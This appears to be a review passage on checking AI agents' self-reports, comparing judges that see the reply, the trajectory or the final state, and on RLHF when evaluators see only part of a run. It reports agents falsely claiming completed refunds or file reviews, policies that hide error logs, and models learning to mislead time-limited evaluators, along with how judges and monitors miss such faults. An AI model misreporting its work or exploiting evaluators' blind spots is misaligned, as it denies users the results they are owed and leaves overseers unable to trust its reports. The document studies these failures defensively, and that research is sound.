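An airline's customer-service agent tells a passenger that it has updated a booking and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives this as an example of false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task when it hasn't. The passenger can't tell from the message that the report is false, because a true one would read the same.

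When an agent describes its own actions, the source for checking that description is the record of its tool calls and their results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose email said a handbook was attached, although its tool call included no attachment. Another agent said it could see a reservation page but had not taken the snapshot that would have shown it. It then added two events to a real calendar, with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status.

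A reply can also contain only accurate statements and still hide a fault, such as the skipped laboratory check in Ghafouri's study of medical agents.

### Four views of a run

An evaluator may see the agent's reply alone, the trajectory, the final state of the environment, or both the trajectory and the final state. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with its tool calls, their results and the reply. The final state is what the agent left behind, such as the database or files. The table shows which of these views reveal each of three faults in a refund that the customer was entitled to.

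| What the evaluator sees | The agent claims a refund it never issued | The agent issues the refund without the required check | The refund tool reports success, but no money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Trajectory | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| Final state | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Trajectory and final state | Visible | Visible | Visible |

In the last column, the agent's reply is false but faithful, because the tool reported success. An evaluator can judge faithfulness from the trajectory alone, but needs the final state to tell whether the customer got the money.

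Many agent benchmarks score only the final state, so they miss checks the agent skipped. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how agents reached their reported successes on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They found that 27% to 78% of these successes contained hidden violations, some in what the agent did and some in how it dealt with the customer.

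### False claims of completion

*MCAIR* (2026) calls a run unfaithful only if the final report claims a success that the trajectory doesn't support, so a run in which the agent fails and admits it counts as faithful.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstate their work. The researchers asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A program then searched the tool outputs for text from each file. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as read if the outputs contained even one line found in no other file.

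Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fitted into every model's context. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only the remaining 152, about a fifth. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review had gaps.

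The LLM judge that classified these reports had the agent's reply, any report the agent had saved, and the program's list of which files the agent had read and which it hadn't, but not the trajectory. The agent had no part in choosing that list, which is enough to refute a claim like "I read every file".

These rates don't apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to be demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior.

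#### Judges that read the whole run

Without a precomputed list, a judge has to find the discrepancy in the transcript. Advani tested this on public runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which checks the final database. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success. Nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs ended this way, but only 3% of the failed telecom runs did, where the simulated customer could check the result. This may be because independent checking discourages false claims, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

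Five LLM judges then rated how likely each run was to have failed. Advani reports the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher rating than a randomly chosen real success, where 0.5 is chance. With the full transcript, the best judge scored 0.58. Removing the agent's closing message produced the highest score under any condition, 0.64. The test used only about 200 runs, so the improvement could be due to chance, but the closing message didn't help. Giving that judge the exact task requirements didn't help much either (0.63).

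The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. All of these runs had failed, but the judges consistently rated a run as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success.

Advani instead recommends a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. The paper also reports that reviewing the most suspicious tenth of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. That comparison is unfair because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can catch only 22% of them. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 don't have this problem, but the classifier's score dropped to about 0.7 when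 it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

Another result provides little evidence about judges. Advani reports that the best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the score measured how well their ratings separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would rate them all alike and score 0.5.

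A judge can also mistake successes for failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a small Mistral model read complete τ-bench transcripts and labeled 97% of the runs failures, including all 64 successes. The paper points out that success depends on the final database, which the transcript doesn't show, and that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The judge also lacked the task's specification, and a stronger model might have inferred more from the tool calls.

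### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Ordinary runs make it hard to tell whether a judge has detected a fault or merely flags many runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi of Utrecht University therefore introduces the faults deliberately. A scripted agent handles simulated support cases by following a written procedure: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so the tools respond to the altered calls. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults.

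Both judges were the same open model, Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the customer's request and the reply, while the other saw every step and had instructions to check each one. The table gives each judge's paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
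| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The zeros were inevitable because the reply-only judge received the same input for each faulty run as for its clean original. Yet its recall on those four faults ranged from 34% to 76%, which would look like moderate success in a study without the clean runs. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

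The reply-only judge's recall depended on the type of case, not the fault. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases where the order had already been refunded, and none of the other 50. Recall was highest for the faults that can occur only where a refund is due. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

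Sorting faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem, because the reply-only judge's flag rate overstates how well it detects serious faults. It flagged 84% of faults that led to the wrong refund or hand-off and 45% of those that didn't, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. All of that discrimination came from the two faults that change the reply. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

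#### Precision when faults are rare

Three-quarters of the runs in this test were faulty, but a company monitoring a working agent might expect something closer to 5%. If f is the share of faulty runs, precision is

f × recall / (f × recall + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate).

The reply-only judge had a recall of 0.613 across all six faults and a false-alarm rate of 0.330. If 5% of runs are faulty (f = 0.05), its precision is 0.0307 / (0.0307 + 0.3135), or about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for flagging runs at random. In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and about 314 of the 950 clean ones.

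The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, so its precision would be 1.00 at any fault rate. With so few runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The judge would then raise about 34 wrong flags alongside 43 right ones, for a precision of roughly 0.55. Both calculations assume the same mix of faults as in the test.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

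The two judges differed in both their instructions and the information they were given. To separate the effects, Mohammadi ran all four combinations with the same model. The table shows paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

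The judge needed to see the steps under either instruction. When it could see them, the instruction accounted for the remaining 0.31. When asked only about the reply, the judge still flagged all 100 runs with an unauthorised amount or a skipped eligibility check, but it flagged 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

The method made some of those 100 faults easier to find than usual. In 75 of them, the agent had refunded the wrong amount but the program had kept the original reply, which stated the correct amount, so the reply contradicted the record. When a real model handled the cases, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded.

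#### Invented promises

The step-checking judge was much worse at the task closest to judging faithfulness. One altered reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The test included four invented promises. The judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three once in 42 runs. In the later experiment, asking about the reply instead of the steps raised paired discrimination on these promises only from 0.18 to 0.26.

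A stronger model might do better, and four sentences are a small sample. Still, an evaluator can check whether an agent followed its procedure and never compare the reply with the record. A separate instruction to find support for every claim in the reply might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

#### Faults that a real agent makes

Injected faults may differ from the ones agents make on their own. In 60 further runs, Qwen2.5 14B handled the cases, and programmed checks found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early.

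The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the 47 that had passed the checks. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. Their balanced accuracies were about 0.69 and 0.73, so seeing the steps gave no clear advantage here. The samples are small, and the programmed checks can't detect two of the six fault types, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. But stopping early usually changes the reply, which gives a reply-only judge some evidence of faults of that kind.

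### Screenshots and the agent's own account

A web agent's trajectory can include screenshots of each page as well as text. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and then tested LLM judges on them. The judges read the agent's actions and stated reasoning. They could also see the final page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), or both. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. Precision is the share of runs the judge called successful that really were.

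| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The final page mostly helped the judge recognise successes, and it barely reduced the number of failures the judge accepted. Lù and colleagues suggest that two formats together distract the judge, but the differences in precision are small enough to be due to chance.

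None of the twelve judges in the study reached a precision of 70%. One reason is that they accepted the agent's account of its actions. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page, and the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent stated in its reasoning that this was the right item, and a judge agreed. The agent's reasoning is part of the trajectory, but it is a claim by the system under review, like a quotation that a chatbot picks to support its own answer.

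### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge can check the agent's account if it can query the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the actions from recorded trajectories to rebuild the final state of databases, folders and office documents, then gave judges tools to examine it. For tasks that involved web searches, the judge could search too. GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 when it read only the trajectory to 72.4 when it also had tools, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3.

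The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks (31 and 25 points) and smallest for the Postgres database (2 and 6). A database command largely specifies what it will change, whereas a list of mouse clicks doesn't show what the resulting slide looks like.

The baseline for those scores is an F1 of about 67, which a judge would get by calling every run a success, since the researchers selected roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for most of the tasks. Neither model reached that without tools. Access to the environment didn't fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the trajectory alone, more than GPT-5 mini scored with tools.

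#### Trajectory, final state or both

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested the views separately. They looked for harm instead of unfaithful replies, but the question of where the evidence lies is the same. One judge read only the trajectory, another had only tools for examining the final state, and a third had both. The model and the definition of harm were the same for all three. The table gives the share of harmful runs that each judge caught.

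| Judge | File-system tasks (44 harmful runs) | Browser tasks (22) | OS-Harm (61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| Final state only | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| Flagged by either of those judges | 93% | 95% | 77% |
| One judge with both views | 91% | 91% | 69% |

For the file-system and browser tasks together, combining the two separate verdicts caught 94% of harmful runs, while the trajectory judge alone caught 53%. In one run that the trajectory judge missed, the agent had saved a decoy card number in place of the user's, but this appeared in the trajectory as an ordinary write.

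The state judge missed other kinds of harm. Some agents had obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything, so the environment held no evidence. In another case the agent had deleted documents, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, whereas the trajectory contained the delete command.

The extra coverage sometimes came with more false alarms. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with human safety labels, combining the verdicts increased false alarms from 6 to 15 of the 86 harmless runs. Balanced accuracy was about 0.80 with or without the state judge, so the combination caught more harm only by flagging more runs overall, including harmless ones. However, OS-Harm's annotators had worked from the trajectories, which favors the trajectory judge. On the other two sets, neither judge raised any false alarms, so the improvement there is real.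 But the browser figures leave out 26 of the 75 runs, because the state judge gave no verdict on them.

Giving one judge both views worked less well than expected. On OS-Harm, the judge with both views investigated less once it had read an account of what had happened. It averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state-only judge, which had the same tools and budget. The judge on FRANK may have taken a similar shortcut when it had a reference summary as well as the article. These results are compatible with those from *AJ-Bench*, where the judges started with the trajectory and gained tools. Reading the trajectory and using tools can be better than reading alone, and using two separate judges can be better still.

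Setia and colleagues also varied the wording of the task while keeping the agent's commands and their results identical. When the task asked for a compliance report, the trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harmful runs. When the task also stated that the actions were authorised, it caught 1 of 6. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. The state judge, which never reads the wording, caught all 6 both times, as expected.

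### Checks without a judge model

A program can answer some questions about a trajectory by comparing the log with a list of requirements. In GroundEval, a person approves a list of what the agent must look at, what it is allowed to see and how recent its evidence can be. The program then scores the answer and the steps the agent took to reach it.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company. An agent was asked whether a certain page had been created on the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026, and it answered no. The page did exist, and the log showed that the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT 5.5, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all of that day's activity.

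GroundEval combines an answer score A and a trajectory score T into

(a × A + t × T) × (1 − v)²

where a and t are weights and v is the rate of access violations. For questions about whether something is absent, a is 0.3 and t is 0.7, because a correct "no" means little unless the agent looked in the right places. Here A was 0, T was 0.273 and there were no violations, so the combined score was 0.191.

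The two judges saw only the question and the answer, so the example shows the weakness of judging from those alone. It doesn't show that a judge with the log and the list of required pages would have made the same mistake.

A fixed rule can also be wrong. Another question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent said yes, because Patty had attended at least one meeting with both of them. GroundEval marked this wrong because Patty's role has no access to meeting transcripts. The rule bases knowledge on database permissions, but people also learn things by attending meetings. The program counted seven violations, yet the published score for this answer, 0.230, equals the formula's result before any penalty.

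In the overall results, the agent's answers to two of the three types of question scored lower when it could search the company's records than when it had only the question (0.063 against 0.220, and 0.359 against 0.487). Searching may have misled the agent, or the scoring may have rejected reasonable answers.

*trajectory-judge* shows how hard it is to write rules that are neither too loose nor too strict. Its eight rules caught every fault of four types but no faults of the other two types. A ninth rule, which required the tools in a set order, caught all 50 repeated lookups but also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other checks. In the web-agent study by Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' own rules recognised only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

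### Labels that the record does not bear out

Programs also label trajectories with terms such as "verified", and researchers then report these labels as facts about the agent. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested such labels by giving eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They had planted the errors, so they knew what the calculator should have returned.

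In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The labels recorded that the final answer was correct, that the error hadn't spread and that the model hadn't verified anything. Each label was right by its own rule, but none recorded that the model had replaced the tool's result with a different one. In the terms used here, the 6 was factual but unfaithful to the tool output.

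Individual models silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the errors whose effect the program could trace in this way. These shares are approximate because the program searched for certain phrases to decide whether a model had noticed the error.

"Verified" was the least reliable label. The program applied it whenever a model repeated a calculation, so a model stuck in a loop was labeled as having checked its work. One of the researchers reviewed 81 runs and agreed with the label on 83% of them, but kappa was only 0.29 because genuine checks were rare. Two other people judged 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the program's labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. With only 40 runs, this second figure is uncertain, but it suggests the concept is unclear even to people who have the whole record.

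Changes to the software can alter the results even when the agent's behavior stays the same. For one model, the program initially couldn't determine whether 56 of 155 errors had affected later steps. After the researchers revised the program's rules, only 6 of the 155 remained undetermined. In a separate chemistry test, another model appeared to answer 52% of questions correctly when its tools were supposed to work properly, but the server had mishandled many of its tool calls. In the runs without that problem, the model answered 97% correctly.

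The chemistry test also covered tool outputs that a model can't check by reasoning alone. The models looked up molecular energies in a database, and some lookups returned wrong values. In the 702 cases where the effect could be traced, the models used the wrong value 681 times (97%). They repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718 cases. Three models that had often rechecked the calculator on arithmetic problems never rechecked the database. An answer based on a wrong value was faithful to the tool output, so a judge with the complete trajectory would have accepted it, as with the false helipad in Li's map records.

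## When judgments feed back into revision or training

Suppose a user asks for a product description written entirely in lower case. A judge that sees only the description may mark it down for missing capitals. If nobody acts on that judgment, the only harm is one wrong mark, but if the model revises the description to satisfy the judge, it will no longer follow the user's request.

### Revising on a judge's advice

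Kumar and colleagues built a loop of this kind around IFEval, whose requirements a program can check. They started with 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the defects in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and the program checked the new version. They used a program for this last step because another judge might have shared Gemini's mistakes and counted them as improvements.

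The blind judge saw only the response, while the informed judge also saw the user's instruction. For comparison, the researchers tried a bare request to revise and a report from the checker, which is always right. They then ran the loop on HaluEval questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting text, and on GSM8K arithmetic, where it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

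| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Checker's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, models revising with the blind judge's reports fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that they had already met. With the bare request, they fixed 98 and broke 56. So the reports did not help the models find their failures, and they led to about six times as many broken requirements. The judge had wrongly objected to 185 of the 331. The other 146 were broken by edits aimed at something else.

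In a run with 300 of the responses, each round with the blind judge lowered the share of requirements met, from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. The share rose to about 93% over three rounds with the informed judge, and to 89.9% with the bare request.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which the judge saw the user's request without its checkable requirements, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, whereas showing the judge the bare request had raised it by 5.9 points on the same responses.

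#### Where the harm is less clear

On HaluEval's questions, the blind judge's reports lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the bare request to revise lowered it by 3.0, a difference well within chance. Most of the loss with the reports may come from asking the model to revise at all.

On arithmetic, the bare request did by far the most harm, leading the model to change 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its text by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a sum. The bare request may also have done more harm because it applied to every solution, whereas a judge left a solution alone if it found no fault.

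The informed judge's advantage is also uncertain. On IFEval it beat the bare request by only 1.3 points, and in the first round of the smaller run it was slightly behind. It still objected to about half of the requirements that the responses already met. Showing the judge the instruction prevented the harm, but it isn't clear that its report helped.

The choice of judge affected the benefit of informed reports more than the harm of blind ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, blind reports again lowered the results on all three datasets, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points. Informed reports now raised all three, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. The changes went in the same directions in two repeat runs.

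Acting on only the blind judge's most serious complaint cut the loss on IFEval from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge a random 63% of the requirements worked much better, turning a 12-point loss into a 4.2-point gain, close to the 4.8-point gain from showing it all of them.

### Training on what the evaluator can see

A bad training signal can do more harm than a bad revision because it can change how a model behaves in every later conversation, not just spoil one answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lang and colleagues analyze mathematically what an agent learns from this process when the people see only part of what it did.

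Their model has four parts.

- s is the full sequence of what happened, and G(s) is its true value to the evaluator.
- O(s) is what the evaluator observes, for example a log.
- B(s′ | o) is the evaluator's belief, the probability they give to each possible sequence s′ after observing o.
- G_obs(s) is the evaluator's estimate of the value, Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′.

When comparing two logs, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher estimated value, and does so more reliably when the gap is bigger. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns the estimated value, G_obs, instead of the true value, G, and trains the agent to maximise the average estimated value, J_obs, instead of the average true value, J.

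The evaluator's estimate, G_obs, can be higher or lower than the true value, G. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is defined the same way for G − G_obs. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to another behavior, normally the one that is truly best.

- An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
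- An agent shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower. It gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

The theorem covers cases where each sequence always produces the same observation. If RLHF favours a behavior that isn't truly best, and doesn't also favour the truly best behavior, then the behavior it favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

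For any behavior, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The favoured behavior has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best behavior, and the two definitions cover these two cases.

#### A hidden failure

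In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The attempt succeeds half the time. The total value is 11 if the attempt succeeds, −4 if it fails and the failure appears in the log, and 1 if the agent stops after installing the driver. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the total for a failure to −5 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

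After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message that the driver was installed, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the estimate is (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest failure.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
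| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy in the second row, which hides errors. Hiding them raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, so the policy shows deceptive inflation. RLHF stops favoring this policy only if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure.

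#### An unnecessary log

The second example reverses the problem because success is silent. The agent has installed Python and may try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, again with a 50% chance of success. A silent success is worth 6, a failure 0, and stopping after Python 1. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, so a success with the log is worth 5.

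Suppose a sceptical evaluator sees only a 10% chance that NumPy is available when the log is silent. The estimate for a silent log is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True average value | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Installs NumPy with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects the long log, which is overjustification. This stops the evaluator from underrating the agent but loses half a point of real value.

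More trust doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator assumes a 90% chance of success when the log is silent, its estimate for a silent log rises to 5.5. The agent then does best by stopping after Python and letting the evaluator assume the rest.

#### What the evaluator has to believe

The theorem allows almost any belief, sensible or not, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. In the two examples, the evaluator considers only explanations that could have produced the log. Lang and colleagues also assume that the evaluator chooses by calculating expected values. They accept that people don't do this, but expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

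A more important assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs don't adjust to the agent's behavior. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, so the agent would have no incentive to mislead. In the CUDA example, someone who knew that the agent always hides errors would treat a log that mentions no errors as a failure and value it at −5.

The model also leaves out what an agent chooses to tell the evaluator about its work, since the log depends only on what happened. An agent that can falsely write that it issued a refund has another way to raise its rating.

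#### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Designers who know what the evaluator observes and believes can interpret the feedback differently. They can treat approval of a silent log as evidence about the mix of events the evaluator had in mind, rather than about what the agent did.

Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback may not be enough to determine the true values. It leaves undetermined a constant, which doesn't matter, and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the values that some reward function could produce and that would leave all the evaluator's estimates the same. In the NumPy example there is no ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Feedback gives only an average value for the two cases, so a learner could still conclude that suppressing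 messages is very good.

The researchers tested the correction in four simulated versions of these examples, using a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best behavior, while the corrected version found it in three cases. The researchers attributed one of those three to luck because the ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

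The main practical obstacle is finding out what evaluators believe, since nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events in a long agent run. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace sequences with features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because the hand seemed to hold the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as approval of grasping.

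In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. If evaluators never form different beliefs about two features, their feedback can't separate the features' values. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate the evaluator's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

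### Experiments with training

A shop's chatbot can read the product table, but the customer usually sees only what the chatbot says about it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some models for this situation on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the model trained on the later ratings said that none did.

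The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the product lacked what the person needed, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
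| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference does not show in the immediate ratings. To see it, people only needed to learn whether the product met their requirement, not see the whole table. But this works only for claims whose consequences the customer notices. In the study, people who didn't buy anything got no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable would have escaped blame. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios and one small model, and a language model supplied the ratings used in training.

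In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in agents. They found that rewarding the visible outcome increased hidden rule-breaking, while basing the reward on the full record as well reduced it.

#### Evaluators with the source but little time

Evaluators who are given the source may not have time to read it all. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators the source but limited their time. For questions about long passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to review the question, the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly 15 minutes to read. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to review the problem and the model's program.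 They could write their own test cases and run the program, but they didn't see the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. The table covers items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
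|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, which could fool even evaluators who checked them. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

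Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The training signal therefore came from an evaluator without the passage, even though the human evaluators had it. According to the original paper's first author, this setup followed the earlier debate experiments, in which judges couldn't read the story. But those judges had verified quotations and often an opposing debater.

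The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut the passages so heavily that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the replication, each trained model ended up choosing the same letter, "A" or "B", nearly every time.

Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the short passages and the blind reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

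Access to the passage clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the replication can't separate the effect of restricting the model's access from that of restricting the reward model's, since a model that can't read the passage will struggle whatever the reward model sees. It also doesn't explain why the original model became more misleading, because the newer model didn't show the same decline even under both restrictions. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

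The human results are still good evidence that people who have the source but little time can get worse at catching errors as a model's arguments improve, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce a model with this effect if the model and the reward model had adequate context.

### Rewarding support by the source

The obvious remedy is to give the training evaluator the source and reward the model for staying within it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models that reason step by step over a supplied context. Rewarding only the final answer improved the smallest model's answers but lowered the average faithfulness of its steps, from 67.7 to 63.6 as scored by one LLM judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 as scored by another. Adding a reward for steps that the context supports improved both the answers and the steps, and the larger models also gained.

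Models can exploit a reward for supported sentences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if a checker finds it faithful to the context and −1 if not. Models learned to write sentences that the context supported but that added nothing to the reasoning. The paper therefore adds a penalty for repeatedly returning to the same earlier sentence.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes two other shortcuts, copying and brevity. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker finds supported, s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, and ρ the proportion of sentences that it copied. The reward is

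R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

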